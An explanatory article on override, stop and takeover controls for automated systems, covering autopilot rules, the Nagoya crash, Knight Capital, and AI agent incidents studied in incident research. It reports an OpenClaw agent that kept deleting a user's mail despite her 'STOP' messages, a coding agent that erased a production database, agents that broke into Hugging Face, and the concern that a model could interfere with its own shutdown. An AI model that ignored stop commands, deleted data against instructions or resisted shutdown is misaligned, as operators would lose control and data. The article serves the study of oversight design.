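# Human Override and Control Interfaces for AI Systems: Design, Disputes and Evidence

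## What an override is

An override is an action by which a person replaces or cancels what an automated system is doing or has decided. A driver overrides cruise control by braking, and a doctor overrides a dosing program by prescribing a different dose from the one it recommends. Other controls let people approve an action in advance, stop the system, take over its task, set limits on it or undo what it did. Engineers developed most of these controls for aircraft, factory machines and road vehicles. Software companies now build versions of them into AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps by acting on files, accounts or websites.

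Aviation gives the word a narrower meaning. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on autopilots and related equipment, defines an override as action by the crew to prevent, oppose or alter what a function is doing "without first disengaging that function". A pilot who pulls the control column against an engaged autopilot is therefore overriding it, but one who presses the disconnect button before pulling is not. The wider sense covers both cases, while the narrower one covers only the first, a dangerous situation in which pilot and autopilot act on the aircraft at once.

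### Six controls in one inbox

Suppose a person gives an AI agent access to an email account and tells it to tidy the inbox. The person wants old newsletters gone. Partway through, the agent classes several hundred invoices as clutter. (The example is not far-fetched: in 2026 an agent deleted a user's mail against her instructions.) The operator, meaning whoever uses or supervises the system while it runs, might have any of these controls:

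| Control | When it acts | What it does in the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Set before the run, in force throughout | The account settings let the agent archive mail but never delete it |
| Approval | Before a single action | The agent waits for a yes or no before it deletes the invoices |
| Override | During the run | The operator cancels the deletion of the invoices, and the agent carries on with the newsletters |
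| Stop | During the run | The agent halts, and nobody is sorting the mail |
| Takeover | During the run | The operator sorts the remaining mail by hand |
| Undo | After the action | The operator moves the invoices back out of the trash |

Approval and override are easy to confuse because refusing a deletion and cancelling one both leave the invoices in place. They differ in what happens if the operator does nothing: an agent that needs approval leaves the job unfinished, while one that can only be overridden deletes the invoices.

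*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building agents, recommends human approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files or sending emails, and generally none for reversible ones, such as searching the web. But a deleted email can be recovered for as long as the mail provider keeps it in a trash folder, so whether deleting it needs approval under this rule can depend on a setting that the agent's developer does not control.

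A limit works even when nobody is watching. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Singapore's 2026 governance framework for AI agents, which includes case studies that rank actions by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is, and that bar the agent from taking the highest-ranked actions. However, a limit also blocks an action when the operator wants it.

Stopping and taking over differ in who does the work afterwards. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) separates interruption, which pauses or halts the agent, from takeover, in which the user directly assumes control of the task environment or of steps in the agent's work. It also raises the question of whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step. If that step is a batch of three hundred invoice deletions, aborting at once could save the invoices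 not yet deleted.

Undoing an agent's actions often depends on a third party. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts reversal as part of interruptibility, along with pausing, redirecting and stopping, and adds that the agent must be unable to tamper with any of these mechanisms. It makes whoever controls the environment where the agent acts responsible for reversing the agent's effects. For the inbox, that is probably the email company.

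*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also sorts human authority over robots by timing: approval beforehand, approval when the system escalates a case, interruption, takeover, and review afterwards. Escalation is weak because the system decides when to ask. If an agent's software rates the invoices as clutter with high confidence, nothing triggers a request for approval.

### Means, authority and ability

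People who say that "the human is in control" of a system may mean that the operator has the *means*, the *authority* or the *ability* to intervene. Operators have the means if a working control exists and the system shows enough of its state for them to use it. They have the authority if the rules and the people around them allow them to use it. They have the ability if they can notice the problem and choose the right action in the time available.

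Technical standards deal mainly with means. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the international standards bodies, requires that a controllable system can represent its states to a controller and can accept and execute instructions that change those states. It addresses authority only in its definition of a controller, which must be an "authorized" human or other external agent. The specification describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. This modest claim is right, because any of the three can be missing while the others are in place.

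Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, points to some AI-assisted systems for detecting welfare fraud whose findings take effect automatically, with no point at which a human decision-maker can step in. A caseworker there might have the legal authority to decide the claim and the experience to see that the finding is wrong, but lack the means to override it.

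An example of missing authority is a factory where software predicts when parts will fail and orders a new pump because the pressure is fluctuating. A worker knows that the pump has months left in it and could reject the order with a click. Herrmann writes that many employees will dare to do so only if their organisation protects such decisions. He presents this as obvious and cites no measurement, but the reluctance is easy to understand, since a manager would question the worker if the pump failed the following week.

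A crew may lack the ability to override an autopilot even when the disconnect button works and nobody doubts the captain's authority. The FAA distinguishes "hardover" autopilot failures, which jolt the aircraft and which crews readily detect, from "slowover" failures, which ease it off its path. Without an alert, the crew may not feel a slowover until the deviation is already large. In response, the FAA's guidance for takeoff and approach asks manufacturers to evaluate whether pilots can adequately intervene in any failure that is likely to occur more often than once in ten million flight hours, or that would have hazardous or catastrophic effects if they did not intervene. The FAA also expects designs to let crews cope with a significant disturbance without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength".

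Researchers from computing, psychology, law and philosophy reached a similar list at a week-long seminar in 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt et al., 2025) reports four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access (knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is roughly the means, while epistemic access and self-control belong to ability. Fitting intentions differ from these because a reviewer who has a working control, full permission and plenty of time can still approve everything just to finish work sooner.

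### What operators, developers and regulators want

Operators want final authority over automated systems. In its position paper *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, the pilots' association ALPA Japan asks that pilots have "full and sole authority" to select the level of automation for systems that affect the flight path. When such a system reconfigures itself, ALPA Japan wants pilots to have an immediate way to undo or override the change. Operators also want to stop attending to a task once it is automated, which is the point of automating it. Herrmann observes that if people must routinely correct a system, somebody ought to replace or reconfigure it.

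Developers, the companies that design the system and its controls (manufacturers, in the case of aircraft, vehicles and machines), want it to finish its work without constant help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the aim as oversight without a bottleneck that cancels out the efficiency gained. But overrides also help developers. According to *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017), a system that lets its users intervene is easier to build, because the developer can give less attention to all the possible exceptions. This saves the developer work, but some of that work shifts to the operator, who must handle the unforeseen cases with little warning.

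Regulators want to prevent accidents, whoever would cause them. The US rule on flight guidance systems (eCFR) therefore treats the pilot as both a safeguard and a possible source of mistakes. It forbids the system to create hazardous deviations in the flight path, even when it malfunctions, assuming that the pilot begins to correct within "a reasonable period of time". It also requires controls and alerts that minimise crew error and confusion, and a means of keeping the aircraft from straying too far outside its normal speed range.

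Both views of the pilot are correct, which is why the wishes conflict. Giving the crew sole authority is hard to reconcile with equipment that keeps the aircraft within its speed range when the crew makes an error. But the shorter the "reasonable period" a manufacturer may assume pilots need to react, the less its equipment has to do by itself and the more depends on a pilot who may have been looking elsewhere.

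Lawmakers can make matters worse by requiring a human without specifying the human's role. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who warn that combining a person with a machine can bring out the weaknesses of each, although policymakers expect the strengths of both. The roles they list for the person include correcting errors, justifying a decision to those it affects, and answering for it, and a control that suits one of these roles may be useless for another.

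### The two errors

Nearly every dispute over override controls concerns two errors. The first is that the operator cannot correct a system that is wrong, as when an agent deletes invoices by mistake and the stop button does nothing. The second is that the operator overrules a system that is right, as when an agent correctly sets aside a fraudulent message and the user retrieves it and clicks the link.

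Better information for the operator can reduce both kinds of error, but changing how easy it is to override usually does not. An easier override releases more invoices, but also more fraudulent messages. Whether it helps on balance depends on how often the machine is wrong when the operator thinks it is, which varies between systems.

How much operators trust a system affects whether they override it too rarely or too often. Herrmann uses the distinction between over-trust, which exceeds the system's actual reliability, and under-trust, which falls short of it. An over-trusting operator lets mistakes through even when the override control works perfectly. Under-trust wastes effort and reduces accuracy, because the operator checks and reverses work that was fine.

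Braking assistants in trucks can lead to both errors. Many trucks have an assistant that brakes when the vehicle ahead gets too close. When a car merges just in front of the truck from a motorway access road, the assistant may brake when the driver does not want it to, so some drivers switch it off. They then forget to switch it back on, and it is not running the next time it is needed. Schmidt and Herrmann write that such drivers regularly cause accidents, but they give no count.

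Legal thinking has focused more on machines that go uncorrected than on operators who intervene by mistake. *The Law of Stop* tries to correct this imbalance by treating the power to interrupt as something the law must create, defining who holds it, what triggers it, how others may contest it, and who is liable for a wrongful stop. Liability matters in practice because someone who halts a system that was working correctly may cause a loss, and fear of having to pay for it could keep operators from using a stop button that works.

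### Intervention interfaces

Schmidt and Herrmann define an *intervention* as a user's action during the operation of an automated system that diverts it from its predefined behaviour. They were writing about autonomous cars, smart homes and automated factories, and they placed intervention between continuous supervision and advance configuration, neither of which they thought suited these systems. People are bad at watching a reliable system for hours and then reacting in a crisis, and they have no reason to watch it while it is doing what they want. Advance configuration covers only what somebody foresaw. An intervention user interface keeps the user unobtrusively aware of what the system is doing, suggests ways to change it and applies changes immediately.

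Schmidt and Herrmann explain the idea through *granularity of control*, the number of actions a person needs to get a result. Someone parking an ordinary car checks and corrects its movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a parking assistant, the driver only chooses the space and starts the manoeuvre. An autonomous car parks after its owner has walked away. Intervening means returning temporarily to finer control, but it can be unclear what the fine controls then mean. Schmidt and Herrmann ask whether a passenger who presses and then releases the accelerator in a self-driving car wants to slow down or to let the car set the speed again, but they do not settle the question. They also want the interface to make clear whether a change is temporary or permanent. The same ambiguity arises when a user tells the inbox agent to "leave the bank's messages alone", which could apply just for today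 or from now on.

Their six design principles ask for:

- automated behaviour that users can predict and understand;
- visible options for intervening;
- a safe way to try an intervention out, for instance through a preview;
- easy reversal, both of what the system did and of the intervention;
- little demand on the user's attention;
- a clear account of how person and machine share control.

Schmidt and Herrmann adapted these from Ben Shneiderman's rules for interface design and did not test them in experiments. They acknowledge that two of them conflict, because an interface that keeps its options visible takes up some of the attention it should save.

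Herrmann's 2026 account extends the idea from machines in continuous motion to systems that decide case by case, such as software that orders stock for a warehouse. He says a system has *intervenability* if its interface combines the ways of observing and acting that a successful intervention needs. In his account, an intervention differs from other kinds of control because it is temporary. An emergency stop shuts the process down, and because restarting is slow and costly, people avoid pressing it and either put up with what the machine is doing or work around it. A reconfiguration changes the system permanently. His example is an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water to one cup. Turning the knob is an intervention, because the next person still gets the usual coffee. If nearly everyone turns it, somebody should reconfigure the machine by changing the preset.

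Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they take. The first level includes pausing an automatic parking manoeuvre while children pass. The second includes taking over the steering, and the third includes changing a threshold or rule for the current case. The fourth is experiment, such as raising an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed. At the fifth level, the user sets a change for a future period or type of case. At the sixth, the user adjusts several connected processes and has to consider the side effects.

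Herrmann proposes giving the truck driver a button that suspends the braking assistant for a preset time. The assistant then switches itself back on and signals that it has done so, which means the driver can't forget to reactivate it. The dilemma partly remains because the time can run out while cars are still merging. Herrmann leaves it to the organisation to check whether the chosen time is too long or too short.

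None of this has been properly tested. Herrmann derived his levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did no empirical study of his own. He knows of no complete intervention interface that anyone could test, only isolated examples such as the party button on a heating system. Laboratory studies are also hard to arrange, because people intervene in exceptional situations that an experimenter cannot anticipate or systematically reproduce.

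## Stopping a system and leaving it safe

Whether a stop control protects people depends on the condition it leaves the system in. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can be left without causing further harm. A bench saw reaches one when its blade stops turning, but switching something off cannot put an aircraft at cruising altitude into a safe state.

### The emergency stop on a machine

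Some of the most detailed rules for stopping a system were written for factory machinery. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action set off the emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

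The stop also latches, meaning it stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command works, and the reset itself does not start the machine. If a colleague releases the button while a worker has an arm inside to clear a jam, that alone will not set the machine moving. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of an earlier edition, adds that people can reset the stop only where it was triggered.

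ISO also wants the manufacturer to work out in advance what will happen when someone presses the button, so that the person deciding whether to press it does not have to. Herrmann observed that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly. The standard does not remove that reason for hesitating, but it does remove the fear that pressing the button will make the danger worse.

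Manufacturers may not use the emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. Unlike a guard over a blade, an emergency stop does nothing until somebody notices the danger.

How the machine should come to a halt is a separate choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop |
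|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or a mechanical brake halts it | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled halt, then power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled halt | On | No |

A category 2 stop suits a robot arm that has to hold its position between jobs. It is not acceptable in an emergency because a motor that still has power could move again if its controls failed. Aborting an AI agent immediately resembles a category 0 stop, and letting it finish its current step before removing its access resembles category 1. Pausing an agent but leaving it with its passwords is closest to category 2.

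### Where cutting the power does harm

Cutting the power suits a saw because the danger comes from the moving blade and no task has to be completed before it stops. The blade still coasts for a while, so a manufacturer may prefer category 1 and use the motor as a brake. Other machines become more dangerous when they lose power. Leuze, which sells factory safety equipment, gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which can drop under its own weight after the compressed air is shut off. A magnetic chuck may have to stay on throughout the stop to keep hold of the workpiece. ISO therefore requires that the stop create no additional hazards, and it exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

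An airliner must keep moving to stay in the air, and its safe state is on the ground. Landing safely requires a working aircraft and a pilot or an autopilot to fly it. Disconnecting the autopilot leaves the aircraft in flight, and the crew must then fly it by hand.

A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, so the hard shoulder or the next exit is usually safer. An automated car therefore needs its steering, brakes and sensors to keep working for some time after the decision to stop, unless a driver is ready to take over.

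Software can also stop at a bad point in a task. Suppose a program moves $100 between two accounts by subtracting it from the first and then adding it to the second. If somebody kills the program between the two steps, the $100 disappears. Database software guards against this with *transactions*, groups of changes that it either completes or undoes. After a power failure, the database uses its log to reverse any unfinished transactions.

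That protection covers only changes inside the database. An agent that has updated a customer's record, emailed the customer and instructed a bank has acted on three systems that share no transaction. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. The business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, has completed or can still be stopped.

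### What a delay costs

No stop takes effect at the moment something goes wrong. If the harm builds up at a steady rate, a simple formula gives its size:

*Harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the control + time for the control to take effect)*

Suppose an agent is deleting five messages a second. The operator takes 20 seconds to notice, 5 to decide and 10 to reach the control, which takes another 5 to work. The agent deletes 200 messages in those 40 seconds.

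The times are invented, but the formula helps to compare remedies. Putting the stop button where the operator is already looking might remove the 10 seconds spent reaching it, which would reduce the deletions to 150. Limiting the agent to one deletion a second would reduce them to 40, even if the operator were no faster. Limiting the rate is often the better remedy, because developers can set a rate precisely but can do little about how quickly a distracted person notices a problem.

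The formula fails when the harm happens all at once. An agent that erases a database with a single command has done all the damage before anyone can react, and only a limit, an approval or a backup would have helped. The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the stop, such as from a payment already on its way.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading that its staff did not intend and could not quickly stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order. Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that routed its orders to the market, because a technician had missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, whose code was still on the eighth server.

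Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled the customer's order. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the function no longer stopped when the order was filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades.

Knight lost time at nearly every stage in the formula. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight also had no adequate procedure for such an incident, so its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and raised the rate of harm.

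Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and sold short. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, Knight would have passed its limit in about a second.

Stopping the router did not put Knight in a safe state either. The firm still held the positions, and their value could keep changing until it found a buyer. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved most sharply.

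The SEC punished Knight under its 2010 market access rule, which already required brokers to have automatic checks that block orders above preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and clearing houses to test their systems and report serious failures. The regulation does not cover most ordinary brokers.

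In September 2013, after a separate failure halted trading in Nasdaq stocks, the SEC's chair also pressed the exchanges to develop kill switches. Several exchanges, including Nasdaq, later gave member firms a control that cancels all of a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. This control would have suited Knight well, because it works at the exchange and doesn't require the broker's staff to understand what their system is doing.

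### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and direct through messaging apps. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". She posted screenshots and an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

Yue had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter summary to stay within the model's input limit. The agent lost her instruction in the process.

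At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent went on issuing commands to clear out old mail. She then ran to the Mac mini on which the agent was running. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, report that she ended the process there, after the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. (The loss may have been less final than that. One of the agent's notes in the screenshot refers to moving mail to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.)

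By 6:01 Yue had noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent. All of the delay after that came from reaching a control that worked. She could not stop the agent through the chat, where she had given it its task, but she could through the computer's operating system, which can end a program whatever the program is doing.

Soon afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) lengthened the list of chat phrases that halt a run, in beta release 2026.2.24. The additions included "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, "do not do that", and stop words in several other languages. The release notes do not mention Yue, but two of the phrases match what she typed, which suggests that the earlier version had treated her messages as ordinary conversation.

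The phrase has to be the whole message to count as a match. This is reasonable, because an operator who writes "stop at the first invoice" is giving an instruction and does not want the agent to halt. But "Stop don't do anything" would probably still fail to stop the agent, and people in a hurry do not choose their words to match a list. A stop button avoids this problem because it does not depend on wording.

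### What 695 incidents show

Yue's case is one of 695 in a study by Wang and colleagues of how interaction between people and AI agents breaks down. The researchers searched 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, by product name, tag and words in the title, and found 979 candidates. They removed 29 duplicates and then 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction with people.

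They sorted the remainder into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could fall under several. They also separated incidents by autonomy, which they called low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions and high if the agent proceeded on its own in between. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well. Three of the kinds concern stopping:

| Kind of failure | What it means | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
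|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Somebody tries to stop the agent or take over, and this does not restore human control | 42 | 25 | 17 |

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how common these failures are. That record probably favours severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and companies rarely publicise the failures they catch themselves. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 cases in all.

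Not all 81 cases of insufficient control involve a broken stop control. In one, a journalist could not steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot away from declaring its love for him, although he could have closed the window at any time. In another, an Amazon Alexa speaker in Germany started playing loud music at 2 am while its owner was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and the music played until police entered the flat and unplugged the speaker.

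The 60 cases without a timely intervention fit the delay formula best. In one of them, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in roughly nine seconds. The 40-second operator in the earlier example would have been far too late. Of these 60 cases, 54 involved high autonomy, as one would expect if agents that work alone do more between human checks. Wang and colleagues are right to draw no statistical conclusion from the split, because the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent and journalists may have chosen them for being dramatic.

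A failed stop can also leave physical work under way. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept mistakenly sending technicians to faults while staff were trying to stop it, and stopping the software did not recall the technicians already on the road.

The most useful finding, which does not depend on the counts, is that people who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to direct the agent, by using another device, calling an administrator or pulling out a plug. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only one more request for the agent to weigh. They also found that developers responding to a failure often had no option between full operation and complete shutdown. Figma, for instance, withdrew an entire design feature because it kept producing copies of Apple's weather app.

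### Stop controls outside the agent

Official guidance now recommends that developers put the stop control where the agent's own software cannot affect it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose more than 100 contributors include Yue, advises developers to make shutdown a privilege of the surrounding system, separate from the agent's decision-making process. It cites a case study of OpenClaw by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which recommends the same separation for kill switches. One reason for the separation is that a model may interfere with its own shutdown.

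Besides pausing and redirecting, the Consensus recommends other steps short of shutting an agent down, such as slowing it or isolating it from sensitive resources, with the response proportionate to the problem. Slowing an agent reduces the rate of harm and gives the operator time, which Knight's technicians lacked, to work out what is happening. To make reversal practical, the Consensus points to a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that somebody can reverse them together. These are recommendations and examples of practice, and the Consensus cites no trial showing that graduated controls limit losses better than a plain stop.

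The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own advice on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the NCSC's central demand, that organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that, besides ending the agent's process, organisations may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

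In most agents, a program on the operator's machine sends text to a model, often in a distant data centre, and receives the next action in return. Cutting the connection to the model prevents new decisions but does not halt a script that the agent has already started, so the operator may have to cut the network connection too.

Other parts of the NCSC's advice are meant to shorten the delay or lower the rate. It says organisations should monitor agents in near real time, and may want to run early experiments during office hours, when people can intervene. It also says they should give each agent only the access its task requires. The NCSC warns that an agent can lose important constraints when it compresses a long conversation, as Yue's did, and suggests repeating critical instructions. Its advice not to rely on prompts alone is more important, because an agent can disregard an instruction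 it still has.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. ISO addressed a similar problem on production lines by requiring each stop button to have a defined *span of control*, the part of the machinery that it stops. Where there is more than one span, people at the button must be able to tell which part it covers. An operator who stops an AI agent seldom knows what the stop covers. Gulf News observes that a quiet dashboard may suggest that the trouble is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

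After its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports, which would remove the human delay altogether. At present, according to Gulf News, its rule for the most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is a sensible default, because the activity is paused even if nobody answers. But in 30 minutes, the agent that deleted five messages a second would delete 9,000. An automatic stop would be much faster, though false alarms would also halt systems that were working correctly.

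Restarting a system needs as much care as stopping it. Gulf News advises businesses to check unfinished transactions and scheduled work first, and to agree beforehand who may approve a restart. Software developers often want interrupted work to resume automatically, because users dislike losing work to a crash. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for version 2026.9.2 list the resumption of eligible interrupted tasks after a restart as an improvement. This is convenient after a power cut, but if it also applied to tasks that the operator had stopped on purpose, it would do what ISO forbids for factory machines, which must stay still after a reset until somebody tells them to start.

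## When operator and automation act on the controls at once

In the FAA's narrow sense, an override occurs when a person pushes on a control that the automation is still moving. A designer can handle the conflict in three ways: the push can disconnect the automation, the system can add the two commands and carry out the sum, or both can stay connected and work against each other.

When automation stays connected to the controls, an operator who overrides it by force can lose control if their grip slips. In September 1993, an Air France Boeing 747 was about to land at Tahiti when its automation began a *go-around*, a climb away from the runway to try again. The pilot held the throttles back by hand and landed anyway. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the lever for one engine then slipped out of the pilot's hand and moved to full forward thrust while other engines were in reverse.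 The aircraft swerved off the runway into a lagoon, and four people had minor injuries.

### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the first officer and autopilot moved two parts of the tail in opposite directions for about half a minute.

The elevator and the horizontal stabiliser both raise or lower the aircraft's nose. The control column moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the tail. The stabiliser, in front of the elevator, pivots to *trim* the aircraft, which means setting the attitude it holds when nobody pushes or pulls the column. The stabiliser has about three times the elevator's area and can overpower it. The heights below come from the FAA, and some of the timings come from a letter by the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (1994).

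| Height | Crew | Automation and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 feet | The first officer, flying the approach by hand, accidentally triggers the go-around levers on the throttles | Thrust rises and the aircraft levels off above its approach path |
| About 1,030 feet | The captain tells him to disengage go-around mode. He pushes the column forward and engages the autopilot | The autopilot engages in go-around mode and, about 3 seconds later, starts trimming the nose up |
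| Down to about 880 feet | He pushes harder and tries the trim switch, which has no effect in this mode | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit after 18 seconds |
| About 700 feet | The crew continue the approach | The autopilot is now off, but the stabiliser stays at its limit. An anti-stall function adds thrust, which pushes the nose up |
| About 510 feet | The captain takes over, pushes fully forward, then decides to go around | Still more thrust raises the nose further |
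| About 1,730 feet | The captain cannot stop the climb | The nose reaches about 53 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalls |

Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died.

The first officer's pushing made things worse. The autopilot was in go-around mode and set to climb, so it countered each push on the elevator by trimming the stabiliser further in the opposite direction. Similarly, if a user moved invoices back into the inbox without changing an email agent's instructions, the agent would file them again.

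For a while, though, the override seemed to work. With the thrust low, the elevator could still balance the stabiliser, and the NTSB found that the crew had brought the aircraft back close to its approach path. They had little warning that the autopilot was trimming the stabiliser against their elevator input. The distinctive sound that accompanied manual trimming did not play when the autopilot trimmed, and the trim wheels turned outside the pilots' forward view in a dark cockpit.

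Airbus had designed the autopilot to behave this way. In most modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) on the column disconnected it. In go-around mode and in land mode, which guides the aircraft down to the runway, no amount of force did. The pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator but not of the stabiliser. The operating manual explained the override as a way "to protect the pilot against AP [autopilot] abnormal behavior". That makes sense if the autopilot has failed and is moving the elevator wrongly, but at Nagoya it was working correctly in a mode the crew did not want.

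### The earlier upsets

A very similar incident had happened at Helsinki in January 1989. The captain of an A300 triggered the go-around levers by accident and pushed against the resulting climb, and the autopilot trimmed the nose up. He disengaged the autopilot before the stabiliser reached its limit, but the nose later rose to more than 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before he recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.

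On 11 February 1991, the crew of an Interflug A310 near Moscow deliberately selected go-around mode after air traffic control told them to go around. The pilot then pushed forward because the climb seemed too steep, and the autopilot trimmed the stabiliser to 12 degrees nose up. As the aircraft climbed through 1,500 feet, the autopilot changed to a mode for capturing the selected altitude. In that mode, unlike in go-around mode, pressure on the column disconnected the autopilot, which left the crew with a badly trimmed aircraft at high thrust. The nose rose to about 88 degrees and the speed dropped to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed again, four times according to the FAA (the NTSB had counted three pitch-ups in its letter). The crew regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally trimming the nose down. Nobody was injured.

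At Nagoya, the autopilot did not disconnect when the pilot pushed on the controls. Over Moscow it did, but only after the stabiliser had moved, and the disconnection set off the upset. Letting pilots disconnect the autopilot by force therefore helps only if it disconnects early or has not been trimming against them.

### The dispute over responsibility

Airbus had offered a remedy in June 1993, ten months before Nagoya. Its service bulletin A300-22-6021 described a change to the flight control computers so that a force above 15 kilograms would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. But Airbus classed the change as "recommended", citing operational benefits or passenger comfort, and no authority had made it compulsory. China Airlines judged it not urgent and put it off until the computers next needed repair.

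Japan's investigators faulted both Airbus and China Airlines. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists twelve contributing factors. Several concern the crew, who did not understand the override function, coordinated poorly and handed over control late. Others concern the position of the go-around lever, the unclear manual and the lack of any alert to the growing mistrim. The last factors listed are that the modification had not been made, that Airbus had not called it mandatory, and that the French authority had not promptly ordered it. The FAA later described the investigation as focused primarily on crew error, which understates the attention the report gave to other factors. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reflects the report more accurately. France and Taiwan both filed comments,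 which fill nearly fifty pages at the back of the Commission's report.

The bulletin's classification seems to me mainly responsible for the delay, because an airline that reads "passenger comfort" on a bulletin has little reason to take computers out of service early. Airbus was also better placed than any single airline to see the pattern in the earlier upsets, and the summaries it sent out lacked the technical background operators needed to understand the danger. In its defence, Airbus had told crews in its manual to disconnect the autopilot rather than push against it, and had described the risk of mistrim.

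The work went quickly once authorities required it. Taiwan's authorities ordered the change on 3 May 1994, and China Airlines had finished it by 7 September. France issued a directive in August, allowing 24 months. The FAA's directive took effect on 2 November and gave operators 10 days to revise the flight manual and 60 days to modify the computers. In December, Airbus changed the modification's status from "recommended" to "mandatory".

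The NTSB did not think the bulletin went far enough, because even after the change, no amount of force on the column would disconnect the autopilot below 400 feet. Airbus reasoned that pilots need only slight inputs so close to the ground, and that the forces should not grow very high before landing. The NTSB replied that the stabiliser would still have time to reach its limit. It asked for a disconnect that worked at any altitude and in any mode, and for an alert whenever the stabiliser moved.

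It cited Boeing and Douglas aircraft as the better model. Their autopilots disconnected in several ways, including when the pilot's and the autopilot's elevator commands differed, and some aircraft cut off the electric trim when the column moved against it. (The 737 MAX later had a function that this cutoff did not stop, which the section on limits discusses.) But in July 1996, a pilot's manual input while the autopilot was flying a Douglas-designed MD-11 led to a violent pitch-up of 2.3 g and four injuries. The NTSB later recommended changes to the MD-11's autopilot too.

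### From the accident to paragraph (l)

Until 2006, the US autopilot rule required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot quickly, but it did not specify what should happen if they pushed on the controls without disengaging it first.

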